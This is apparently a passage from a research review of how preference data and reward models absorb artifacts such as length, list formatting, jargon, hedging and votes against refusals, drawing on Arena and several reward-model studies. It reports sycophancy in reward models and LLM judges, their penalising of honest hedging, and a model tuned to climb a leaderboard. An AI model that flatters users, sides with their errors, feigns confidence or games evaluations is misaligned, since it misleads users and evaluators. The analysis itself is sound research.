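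Exact cancellation always occurs when raters follow the Bradley-Terry model on quality alone, because the mean differences are then tied to the overlaps. The appendix to Moya and colleagues' paper treats it as a coincidence that almost never occurs, which would be right if the mean differences could take any values, whatever the overlaps. Raters who judge on quality alone are a natural case to consider, given the paper's assumption that artifacts don't affect human preferences. *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up, restates both mechanisms under the assumption that preferences depend only on the features that matter.

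The best defence is a remark in the paper's discussion that the theory requires only statistics about feature differences, not Bradley-Terry raters. The remark is true, and the theorem's algebra is correct. But under that defence, the theorem shows what happens when something other than quality has shaped the data, not that artifacts gain weight even when raters' choices reflect quality alone.

### What breaks the cancellation

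Some datasets have no raters. When developers take every chosen response from a large model and every rejected one from a small model, the overlaps don't constrain the mean differences, so the theorem applies in full. If the mean differences stay at 0.2 and 0.1, as in the example above, but the overlap falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the artifact gets a third of the weight that quality gets. The simulation that best matches the formula also had no raters. Moya and colleagues drew its feature differences directly from a distribution.

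A rater habit breaks the cancellation by adding to m_z, and so does a noisy reading of quality. When score gaps are small, DPO amounts to a least-squares fit, and its weights are the ones in the table multiplied by w/β.

Differences in noise probably explain the result of the paper's experiment with a small neural network. The simulated causal features had a noise scale of 1.0, while one shortcut feature tracked quality with a noise scale of 0.15. After the researchers reversed the shortcut, the network picked the better response about 25% of the time, and it did no better with 128,000 training pairs than with 2,000. The experiment confirms that more data can fail to help, but it doesn't show that a model able to measure quality accurately would also rely on the shortcut.

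The cancellation also fails if the artifact never varies separately from something that matters. In one of the paper's demonstrations, the artifact has the same value as one of the causal features in all five items that raters compare. No number of comparisons could then show which of the two they cared about, and training that starts from zero weights would give them equal weight. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* states the general requirement that every combination of the relevant features must have some chance of appearing in the data. Strong but imperfect correlations meet this requirement, but they can require a lot of data because some combinations, such as answers that are both complete and concise, are rare.

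Stopping early matters as well. Suppose raters judge on quality alone, both features have variance 1 and correlation r, and β is 1. In the straight-line approximation, the artifact's weight after training time t (measured in units that depend on the learning rate) is

(w/2) · (e^−(1−r)t − e^−(1+r)t)

The artifact's weight is zero at the start of training and returns to zero in the end, but it is positive in between. At r = 0.5, it peaks at 19% of the true weight on quality. At r = 0.9, it peaks at 40% and takes about five times as long to fall back to 5%. A developer who stops training at a point that looks sensible may therefore release a model that would have unlearned the artifact with more training.

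One of the paper's simulations, in which raters judged only the causal features, shows much the same pattern. Over 15,000 training steps, the weight on the artifacts rose past the predicted value and then drifted down, but it was still too high at the end. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to score gaps too large for the straight-line approximation. Slow unlearning would also produce this curve, and longer training would help show how much of the mismatch it explains.

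Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the calculation. In a linear simulation with a correlation of 0.75 between artifacts and causal features, reversing the artifacts left accuracy just below chance, even with 50,000 training pairs. According to the table of settings, the labels depend only on the causal features, so with that much data the artifacts should end up with almost no weight, and reversing them should lower accuracy only slightly. Stopping early wouldn't explain the result either. If the features have equal variance, the first training step gives the artifacts 0.75 times the weight of the causal features, which still leaves accuracy above chance after the reversal.

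More likely, the simulated raters rewarded the artifacts themselves, which would amount to a rater habit. Elsewhere, the same appendix describes preferences that depend on the full set of features. The published code should show which labels the researchers used.

Penalties on large weights, which developers often add to prevent overfitting, have an effect similar to stopping training early. If two features usually occur together, giving each a weight of 0.5 predicts almost as well as giving one of them a weight of 1. But a penalty on squared weights is only 0.5 when the weight is split, compared with 1 when it is all on one feature, so it favors splitting. Bombari and Mondelli show that the penalty strength that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the artifact. Tuning a model for test accuracy can therefore make it rely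 more on artifacts. They also show that, in one simple class of nonlinear models, having many more parameters than necessary acts like an extra penalty.

A model trained on too few examples can give weight to an artifact even when the data has no noise and the model fits it perfectly. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) studies regressions in which many sets of weights fit the data perfectly and training picks the set with the smallest weights overall. In its example, a model without the artifact needs a weight of 2 on one causal feature. Giving the artifact a weight of 1 allows a perfect fit with smaller weights overall. More data would help here by ruling out the wrong solutions.

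### Why networks prefer some features to others

The models discussed so far start with a fixed list of features. A neural network has to construct its own, and some are much easier to construct than others. For example, counting words takes much less computation than checking a proof. A large body of theory covers this difference, but most of it is about classification rather than preferences.

Early work on simplicity bias emphasised its benefits. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes a result by Valle-Pérez and colleagues that many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complicated ones. A network is therefore biased toward simple rules before it has seen any data, which helps explain why networks that could memorise their training data often learn a general rule instead.

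In 2020, Shah and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case of the same tendency. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes their experiment, in which each image combined a handwritten digit with a vehicle. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the trained networks used only the digit. Swapping the car for a truck did not change their output, and neither larger networks nor combinations of several networks solved the problem. Such networks can respond to the vehicle, however, and the 2026 paper finds some that do by using a method based on the strongest components of a network's weights.

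Both halves predicted the class perfectly, so a network could ignore one without doing worse in training. Later studies found that networks can use an easy feature even when a harder one predicts better. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports this for pictures of tissue, cloth and ground surfaces, where the networks relied on a few broad, smooth patterns although the fine detail was more informative.

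The study explains this by gradient starvation, an effect that also follows from the DPO loss. The gradient from each preference pair is proportional to one minus the probability that the model already gives to the actual choice, so a pair at 95% has a tenth of the effect of a pair at 50%. If an easy artifact raises most pairs to 95%, little gradient remains for learning about quality. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), which used artificial data with yes-or-no features, strongly correlated artifacts kept substantial weight even after the network had learned the right feature confidently. Retraining on more balanced data reduced that weight.

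Researchers disagree about where the preference for easy features comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises controlled experiments in which nonlinear networks favoured features that were easier to extract. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and absent in linear models. The paper also cites work that found a preference for simple functions in networks with random weights and attributed it to the networks' design rather than to training. The two findings are compatible, since a network's design could favour simple rules and training could then reinforce the tendency. For reward models, the findings suggest that the linear calculations above may underestimate artifact weight, because they treat a word count and a correct judgement of a proof as equally easy to extract.

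Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the idea to predict how the amount of training data affects which rule a model learns. They treat learning as compression, where the best rule minimises the combined length of its own description and the information needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and gets 90% of labels right, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and gets 98% right. The shortcut needs about 0.47 bits of corrections per label, and the better rule about 0.14. The shortcut therefore gives the shorter total when there are fewer than roughly 2,700 examples.

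Preference labels are much noisier than this. If the shortcut predicts 63% of choices and the better rule 70%, the better rule becomes worth using only after about 13,000 examples. In this account, more data removes the shortcut because the better rule makes it unnecessary. That never happens in the noisy-quality example, where the artifact still helps predict choices because the model's reading of quality is noisy.

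More data can also make a model rely on an artifact. Kasetty and colleagues identify cases in which a small dataset protects a model because the unreliable cue is complicated. Only a large dataset lets such a cue improve predictions enough to outweigh its complexity. A watermark or a word count is simple enough to learn from a small dataset. The writing style of a particular chatbot may take far more examples to learn, so a larger preference dataset could stop a model from relying on simple artifacts but teach it subtler ones.

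## Studies of preference data: what raters' choices record

Whether an artifact gains weight depends partly on how much more of it the chosen responses have than the rejected ones. Researchers can measure this difference in real datasets if they know which features to look for. An older language task showed how easily dataset builders can overlook such features.

### Clues left by crowd workers

In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the premise. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on words and word pairs to guess the label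 from the hypothesis alone. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with 35%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same test to ten datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), models that never saw the premise did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them.

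The clues came from shortcuts workers used to write hypotheses quickly. To contradict a premise, they used words like "nobody" and "sleeping", or wrote "cat" when the picture behind the premise showed a dog. To write something that might be true, they often added a reason, which made the sentence longer. Workers may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions. The guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true hypothesis for a premise about two dogs running through a field, and "outdoors" became one of the words most indicative of a true hypothesis. Three leading systems scored about 85% on SNLI overall, but only 69% to 73% on the examples that the simple classifier got wrong.

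Models can also learn the habits of individual workers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) added the identity of each question's writer to the input of BERT, an early language model, and its accuracy on a science quiz dataset rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. When the test questions came from workers who had written none of the training questions, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than with a random split. To check whether some workers wrote harder questions, they moved a small share of a prolific worker's questions into the training set. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points, so much of the difficulty came from the model's unfamiliarity with that worker's habits. Moving examples made little difference on MultiNLI, which had 380 workers and about 400,000 examples.

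The problem remains when language models replace the workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers can also predict the labels of model-written hypotheses from the hypotheses alone. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar patterns.

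### Finding features without a list

Crowd workers on these datasets wrote the text themselves, but people who rate chatbots usually only choose between answers, so their habits show up in which answers they choose. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for describing such choices without deciding in advance what to look for, and applied it to seven preference datasets. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because raters may choose those answers for their correctness, which the method is unlikely to detect.

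An embedding model first turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning. Subtracting the list for response B from the list for response A describes how the two differ, but nobody can interpret the resulting numbers. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, separately for each dataset and without using the raters' choices. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct each difference from only 32 features, of which about four are active for any given pair. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when response B does.

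A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature has a large value and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". Another model checks the description on 300 other pairs by judging which response fits it better. The researchers keep the feature if these judgements correlate with its values more than chance would explain. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. Only about five passed when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of summarising data. The descriptions are still rough, since the average correlation was only 0.33. With so few features, the method will also tend to miss small habits, such as raters' liking for the phrase "rather than".

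Only then do the researchers bring in the choices. For each feature, they fit

P(A wins) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

where σ is the logistic function, z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant. A positive β means that responses with more of the feature tend to win, even after accounting for length. The researchers convert β into the average change in a response's predicted win rate.

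This β can differ from the weight that raters give to the feature, because the regression includes only that feature and length. In the earlier example of raters who judge on quality alone, a regression that left out quality would give the artifact a weight of about 0.2 instead of zero. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not have caused the choices, but add that models can learn from such features anyway. According to the theory above, how much a reward model learns from them depends on how well it can measure what the raters were responding to.

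### What the choices favour

To see how much these features capture, the researchers used all 32 together to predict choices and compared the result with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives the AUC for the five datasets they studied most closely. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

| Dataset | Source of the choices | 32 features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
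|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors voting on answers to their own prompts | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | People recruited to discuss values and contentious topics | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | Raters with similar instructions, choosing among four answers | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | Readers upvoting comments | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | Raters judging helpfulness or harmlessness | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

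The average share is 67%, which is high for a method that describes each pair with about four numbers. It is this high partly because the reward models are not very accurate themselves. On LMArena, the features do almost as well as a reward model that reaches only 0.716, and both fail to predict many of the votes.

The researchers also ran a version of the old test of hiding the premise, this time hiding the prompt. Classifiers that used only the embeddings of the two responses had an average AUC of 0.717, and adding the prompt raised it to at most 0.726. This small gain could mean that raters often reward qualities they like in any answer, whatever the prompt. Movva and colleagues suggest a less worrying explanation, that a response often reveals the request. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" repeats most of what the user asked for. On HH-RLHF, adding the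 prompt helped more, raising the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

Raters can only express a preference about features that vary between the responses they see. PRISM took its answers from 21 chatbots, which differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers meant to reflect diverse values, so they differed more in topic.

A clear artifact of that design was that answers emphasising environmental sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower than others, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In the examples, sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and got an answer about renting or buying second-hand, and another wanted help building a website and got advice on the environmental impact of web hosting. The raters were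 probably rejecting irrelevant answers, but a reward model could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even when someone asks about it.

Some features that raters favour in one dataset are disliked in another. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, which PRISM's raters disliked more than any other feature compared across datasets. Reddit's readers liked answers that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment's raters did not. Different people made these choices about different requests, so the disagreements don't imply that anyone was mistaken. But developers often combine such datasets to train one model. Unless the model can distinguish between the settings, whether it learns to joke may depend on how large each dataset is.

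Refusals had the strongest effect on LMArena, lowering the predicted win rate by 31 points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a harmful or sexual request while the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. HH-RLHF's raters had the opposite preference, and going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points.

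Movva and colleagues then tested what a reward model learns from these votes. They trained one on the LMArena data and measured it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where random guessing would score 25%. On safety questions, the model scored only 8.9%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while its accuracy on the other questions did not clearly change. This is better evidence than the regressions because the researchers changed the labels and observed the effect. But reversing a label both removes a vote for the unsafe answer and adds one for the refusal, so the experiment can't show how much harm the original votes did on their own.

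The votes also affect the leaderboard people use to compare chatbots. When the researchers reversed the same 1,000 labels and recalculated the ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, enough to raise an expected win rate from 50% to 57%.

### Written principles and adjusted rankings

Another way to describe a preference dataset is to ask a language model what rules would explain it. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show a model individual pairs with the winner marked and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They group similar principles, keep one from each group and have a model apply each of these across the dataset. The principles that best reproduce the real votes become a short "constitution". This reverses Constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles first and a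 model uses them to judge answers.

To check that the principles were informative, the researchers reversed every vote in a dataset whose raters mostly agreed with GPT-4o. Without the principles, GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed votes. Given principles drawn from 65 of the reversed pairs, it matched 66% of the votes on other pairs.

The method also finds contradictions between datasets. A principle favouring neutrality over information matched 58.0% of the PRISM votes it applied to, but only 40.8% of those on LMArena. Movva and colleagues likewise found that PRISM's raters favoured a neutral tone. This makes the PRISM result more convincing, although both methods rely on language models to judge the responses.

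Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. After controlling for the method's other features, 43 of the 50 autoencoder features significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 of the 50 written principles. The principles missed LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers and for formatting. One likely reason is that a language model asked to explain a vote will suggest reasons that sound sensible, while the autoencoder looks for differences between responses before any attempt to explain the vote. But each method found features that the other missed, and the written principles did better on a safety dataset. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may fit the same votes equally well.

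Arena, as LMArena is now called, has a narrower aim. It wants its rankings to reflect what chatbots say more than how they format it. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. It ranks chatbots with a Bradley-Terry model in which each chatbot has a single strength, whatever the prompt. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for length and for the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists:

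P(left wins) = σ(s_left − s_right + γ·z)

Here, s is a chatbot's strength, z contains the differences in style, and γ contains the weights the regression gives them. The length entry in z is the difference in tokens divided by the total for both answers. A 20-token gap counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

With these terms included, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length mattered far more than formatting. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added terms for emojis and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, more than five times the size of any other, and emojis had almost no effect.

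Movva and colleagues, by contrast, found that headings, lists and bold text raised the predicted win rate on LMArena by 19 points, even after accounting for length. Arena's regression estimates each chatbot's strength, while Movva and colleagues did not account for which chatbot wrote an answer. If better chatbots also used more formatting, some of the 19 points would be due to their other qualities.

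Arena's adjustment has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The regression may attribute part of that improvement to style. The researchers hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effects of style and quality.

Arena's *FAQ* confirms that its ranking model still uses style features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two more biases, both in votes that interrupt an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term to its ranking model to correct for each bias.

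These corrections change the rankings but not the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still gets their biases. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, Arena has also offered rankings produced by reward models trained on millions of its users' preferences since July 2026. Any artifact those models have learned can affect these rankings without anyone casting a vote.

### When the preference may be real

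A critic could accept all these figures and still object to the word "artifact". Perhaps people keep voting for long, well-formatted and friendly answers because they want them, in which case a reward model that favours such answers has learned what it should.

Researchers' wording sometimes assumes that a longer response is too long. One principle that Findeis and colleagues tested was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". The model applying the principle marked it as relevant to 97% of the pairs, so it was probably just picking the longer response, whether or not that response was too long. The principle matched 57.1% of the LMArena votes to which it applied, but this is weak evidence that raters prefer padding.

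The preference for lists is the strongest evidence that raters' formatting choices can reflect what they want. Structured formatting predicted votes consistently across the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, and in Community Alignment, writing in prose lowered the predicted win rate by 48 points. One rater, comparing plans for a bicycle tour, wrote that the list made the route easier to read and understand. But an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. A reward model that favors lists for everyone may serve the majority well, but it would not reflect these raters' preference.

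The votes against refusals may reflect real preferences even more directly. Someone who asks for an explicit story and votes for the answer that contains one presumably got what they wanted. Developers can have good reasons to train against such votes, but doing so overrides the rater's wishes rather than correcting an error in how the data recorded them.

Even a real preference may not justify the results of optimising for it. People may well prefer 200 words to 100, for example, without wanting 2,000. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes an automatic test of chatbots that at first did not correct for length or style, because people had shown similar biases in the data its developers analysed. The problem became apparent once the test was a public leaderboard, and the developers added a correction for length.

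In 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena's leaderboard. Arena's statement, quoted by Willison (2025), called it a customised model "to optimize for human preference". Chen and colleagues found that it dropped in the ranking after they adjusted for style and tone. We can't tell from the votes alone whether voters mistook an appealing style for a better answer or simply enjoyed the style.

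Researchers could test whether people like a feature because it is useful by checking whether they still choose it where it has no use. Chen and colleagues found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. They suggest that some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently when chatbots were searching the web, and it stopped adjusting the search ranking for style by default while it investigated. Both findings suggest that people want a style that suits the request. If so, warmth can be a real preference in many conversations, but giving it the same bonus in every conversation is an artifact. To test length, researchers could pad answers about simple facts, such as opening hours, with words that add no information. If raters still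 chose the longer version, usefulness would be a poor explanation.

Giving raters more time would test whether they use length or confidence as a shortcut. Surge AI describes a vote for an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area, and the voter would surely have chosen differently after comparing the areas. Surge AI sells data labelling and has an interest in making volunteer votes look unreliable, and one example is little evidence of how often this happens. The test should assign raters at random to a quick vote or a careful one with access to sources. If the advantage of long answers shrank in the careful group, haste would explain part of it. If it stayed the same, the critic's case would be stronger.

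The most informative test would be to ask the same people to judge the answers again after using them. A traveller who chose the more detailed itinerary could say afterwards whether the details had helped. Arena's leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, comes closer to this by using signals such as file downloads and retries as well as votes. Comparing these signals with the same users' votes could show whether the features that win votes also lead to fewer retries.

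Measures of behaviour can also contain artifacts. Arena's score for how well agents respond to correction originally counted only the turn after a user had corrected a mistake, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that made none earned nothing. Arena changed the formula in September 2026.

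## Tests on trained reward models

Researchers have to test a trained reward model to find out what it learned, because preference data show only what it could have learned. Three recent studies did this differently. Bharadwaj and colleagues edited responses and measured how the scores changed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) mostly used questions with known answers, so they could count how often an irrelevant feature made a wrong answer win. Verhoeven and colleagues varied which preference pairs the reward models trained on, without editing the responses.

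### Editing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 100 questions for each of five features. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Arena's users. To test flattery, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The questions for vagueness were about language-technology research, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

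Both versions of each response were rewrites. *RATE* (2024), which introduced this procedure, shows with an example why one rewrite is not enough. The researchers added typos to texts that began with a vowel, then had a language model change the opening. One text's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so the opening vowel seemed to have lowered it. But the language model had also fixed the typos. When it rewrote the text again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel made no difference.

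The table shows how often the reward models and the human judges chose the version with more of each feature. The last column shows the effect of extra training the researchers tried as a fix.

| Feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Change in reward models' rate after repair, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | About as often | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Far less often | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) |
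| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) |
| Flattery | Less often than people | About 50% | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) |

The reward models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, so on average they did not favour it, but they lacked people's strong dislike of it. The reward models and the people tended to have opposite preferences on length.

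In the same paper, reward models and the majority of three judges chose different versions of a response in 39.4% of pairs on average, ranging from about 13% for lists to more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. Two judges who each picked lists 89.5% of the time, regardless of the question, would differ on only 19% of pairs, so most of the agreement on lists could come from a shared habit of picking them. For jargon, choices made independently at the rates in the table would differ on 49% of pairs, and the reward models did no better than that.

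The people also disagreed with one another. The paper counts a unanimous verdict as 100% agreement and a two-to-one verdict as 67%, so judges flipping coins would average 75%. The judges reached 72% on length and 74% on flattery, although they could also vote for a tie, which lowers these figures somewhat. No reward model could reliably match such verdicts pair by pair, so the gap between the overall rates is better evidence than the number of disagreements. Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 86%, but the judges for that test were the researchers, who knew what they were testing.

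Rewriting twice cancels accidental changes, such as fixed typos, but not changes the researchers requested. To make an answer vague, they told the language model to touch on a wider range of topics, so the vague version is also broader. In the paper's example, the vague version is also split into labelled points, while the specific version is ordinary prose. Reward models that score lists higher nine times out of ten may have favored the vague version partly because of its layout.

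The researchers also had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same pairs. These chatbots chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people or the reward models did. They are now old, but developers used models like them to label a lot of preference data. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these chatbots could have made the data favor flattery more.

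### How much the training data explain

All four reward models learned from the same public collection of preference pairs, and its imbalances resemble their behaviour. Besides heavily favouring lists, it slightly favours jargon, which won 54.4% of the time when only one response had it. Models made most of these choices, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) list who judged each part of the collection in *Skywork-Reward*. An earlier reward model called ArmoRM picked the winner in 73% of the 82,000 pairs, and GPT-4 in another 10%. In 8%, the developers applied a rule that a refusal beats compliance if the request is harmful and loses if the request is harmless. The remaining 9% came from people rating responses for helpfulness.

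The slight advantage of jargon in these data may therefore reflect ArmoRM's scoring more than people's preferences. That would fit the test results, in which people rejected jargon about four times out of five. It would also mean that a later reward model learned an artifact from ArmoRM's scores even though no rater had favoured it.

Because the four reward models shared their training data, comparing them can't show that the imbalances caused their behaviour. The repair is a better test because it changes the data. For each feature, the researchers took pairs in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs. For lists and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary examples from Arena, so that the response with the feature wasn't always the rejected one.

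Disagreement with the human majority fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It fell by 3 points for length, which could easily be chance. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and flattery, also within the margin of error. A rise there would make sense because the reward models had already matched people's liking for lists and fallen short of their liking for flattery, so training against either feature would move them away from people's choices. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

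A few hundred pairs can change how much weight a reward model gives a feature. But the repair doesn't show where the weight came from, because training on examples in which jargon loses would reduce a preference for jargon whatever its origin. The new pairs also introduce an artifact of their own, an imbalance in the opposite direction, so the result depends on how well the two imbalances cancel.

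### Questions with known answers

Human votes are a noisy standard, as the length judgements show. Fein and colleagues instead used questions with a correct answer. They tested three reward models from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and one from 2023 based on the language model DeBERTa. They describe all five as high-quality, but the DeBERTa model scored 26.4% on RewardBench 2, barely better than guessing. The other four scored between 70% and 89%.

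To test the effect of length, the researchers took many grade-school maths problems and collected three solutions to each: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180, and a padded version of the correct one of about 480. A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct solution over the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

Two further tests used four sets of questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. In one, the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". In the other, the user's message suggested a wrong answer, and the researchers kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion.

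| Reward model | Correct solution beats wrong one | Padded correct solution beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23 points | 24% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27 points | 31% |
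| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 23 points | 58% |

The older reward model favoured length so strongly that padding the correct solutions raised its accuracy from chance to 84%. The four newer models instead often preferred a wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected. That is plausible, though the small language model that padded the solutions may also have made them worse in other ways.

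In a different test, using the responses in RewardBench 2, the same four reward models look biased in favour of length, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between score and length. But longer responses may simply be better there, and some prompts may attract responses that are both longer and higher-scoring. The prompt made a large difference in a further experiment, in which the researchers generated 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts. When they pooled all the responses, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value across the five reward models. Among responses to the same prompt, it averaged only 0.10. The smaller figure is the relevant one for best-of-n sampling, which compares responses to the same prompt.

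Hedging had a more consistent effect. Given two wrong answers to a maths problem, the Skywork Llama model scored the confident one above the hedged one more than 99% of the time. It also scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one 73% of the time. The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could solve the problem. In the one clear exception, on a set of general-knowledge questions, the Allen Institute model usually gave the higher score to a wrong answer that hedged. Raters may well prefer confident answers too, in which case the reward models reproduce their preferences accurately. But a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to sound confident even when it is uncertain, which few people want.

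The researchers also found that the order of the options in a question affects the scores. Earlier work had documented this in chatbots but not in reward models. When a maths question listed four possible answers in a sentence, the Skywork Llama model's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct one came first or last. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the difference was only 2 points. The newer models generally did better when the correct option came first, while the DeBERTa model did better when it came last. Preference datasets contain few multiple-choice questions, so the effect may come from the underlying language model, and reward training never removed it, rather than from the preference data.

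Siding with a mistaken user differs from the flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Their flattering versions mostly changed the tone, and the reward models favored them no more than people did. Here, the user's suggestion changed which answer scored highest. Some agreement is useful, since users are often right. The Allen Institute model favored correct suggestions 99.6% of the time, but it also favored 58% of the wrong ones, on questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion.

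### Whose writing scores highly

Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour text that resembles the writing of particular language models. They took 4,800 responses from 24 models and measured how well each of ten language models predicted each response. From each model's score, they subtracted the median score of the other nine, which should remove the effect of text that every model predicts easily. A high result means the text resembles that model's writing more than the others'.

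The correlations between these measures and the reward scores were weak on average, about 0.1 in size, but some were much stronger. Resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B correlated positively with the scores of all five reward models, from 0.18 to 0.37. The largest of these correlations corresponds to about 14% of the variation in one reward model's ranking of the responses. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to text that resembled Llama 2, while the DeBERTa model gave it higher scores.

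A more likely explanation is that Qwen2.5 gives high probability to a kind of polished answer that many reward models score highly. Some of those answers may really be better, and the measure can't separate style from quality. Training on preference data that contained Qwen's writing can't fully explain the result, because the DeBERTa reward model dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. The reward models also didn't consistently correlate most strongly with the language model they were built from. The larger Qwen-based one had a correlation of 0.06 with its own base model and 0.17 with Llama 3.1.

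Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, had already found a related bias by comparing reward models' scores with Arena votes. They averaged the scores for each chatbot's answers to 805 questions and compared that average with the chatbot's Arena rating. Chatbots with higher ratings mostly had higher scores, but the small model Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO scored above some chatbots that voters rated much higher. The overrated models had all gone through preference training, which could have taught them features that many reward models score highly.

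To correct the bias, Zhu and colleagues adjusted the small model's scores until its predicted win rate against GPT-4o-mini matched the Arena ratings. They then used the adjusted scores to label new training pairs. Training on these pairs raised one reward model's accuracy on a test of chat responses from 68.7% to 73.9%, while the same training without the adjustment raised it only to 68.9%. But matching the Arena ratings also carries over any artifacts in Arena's votes.

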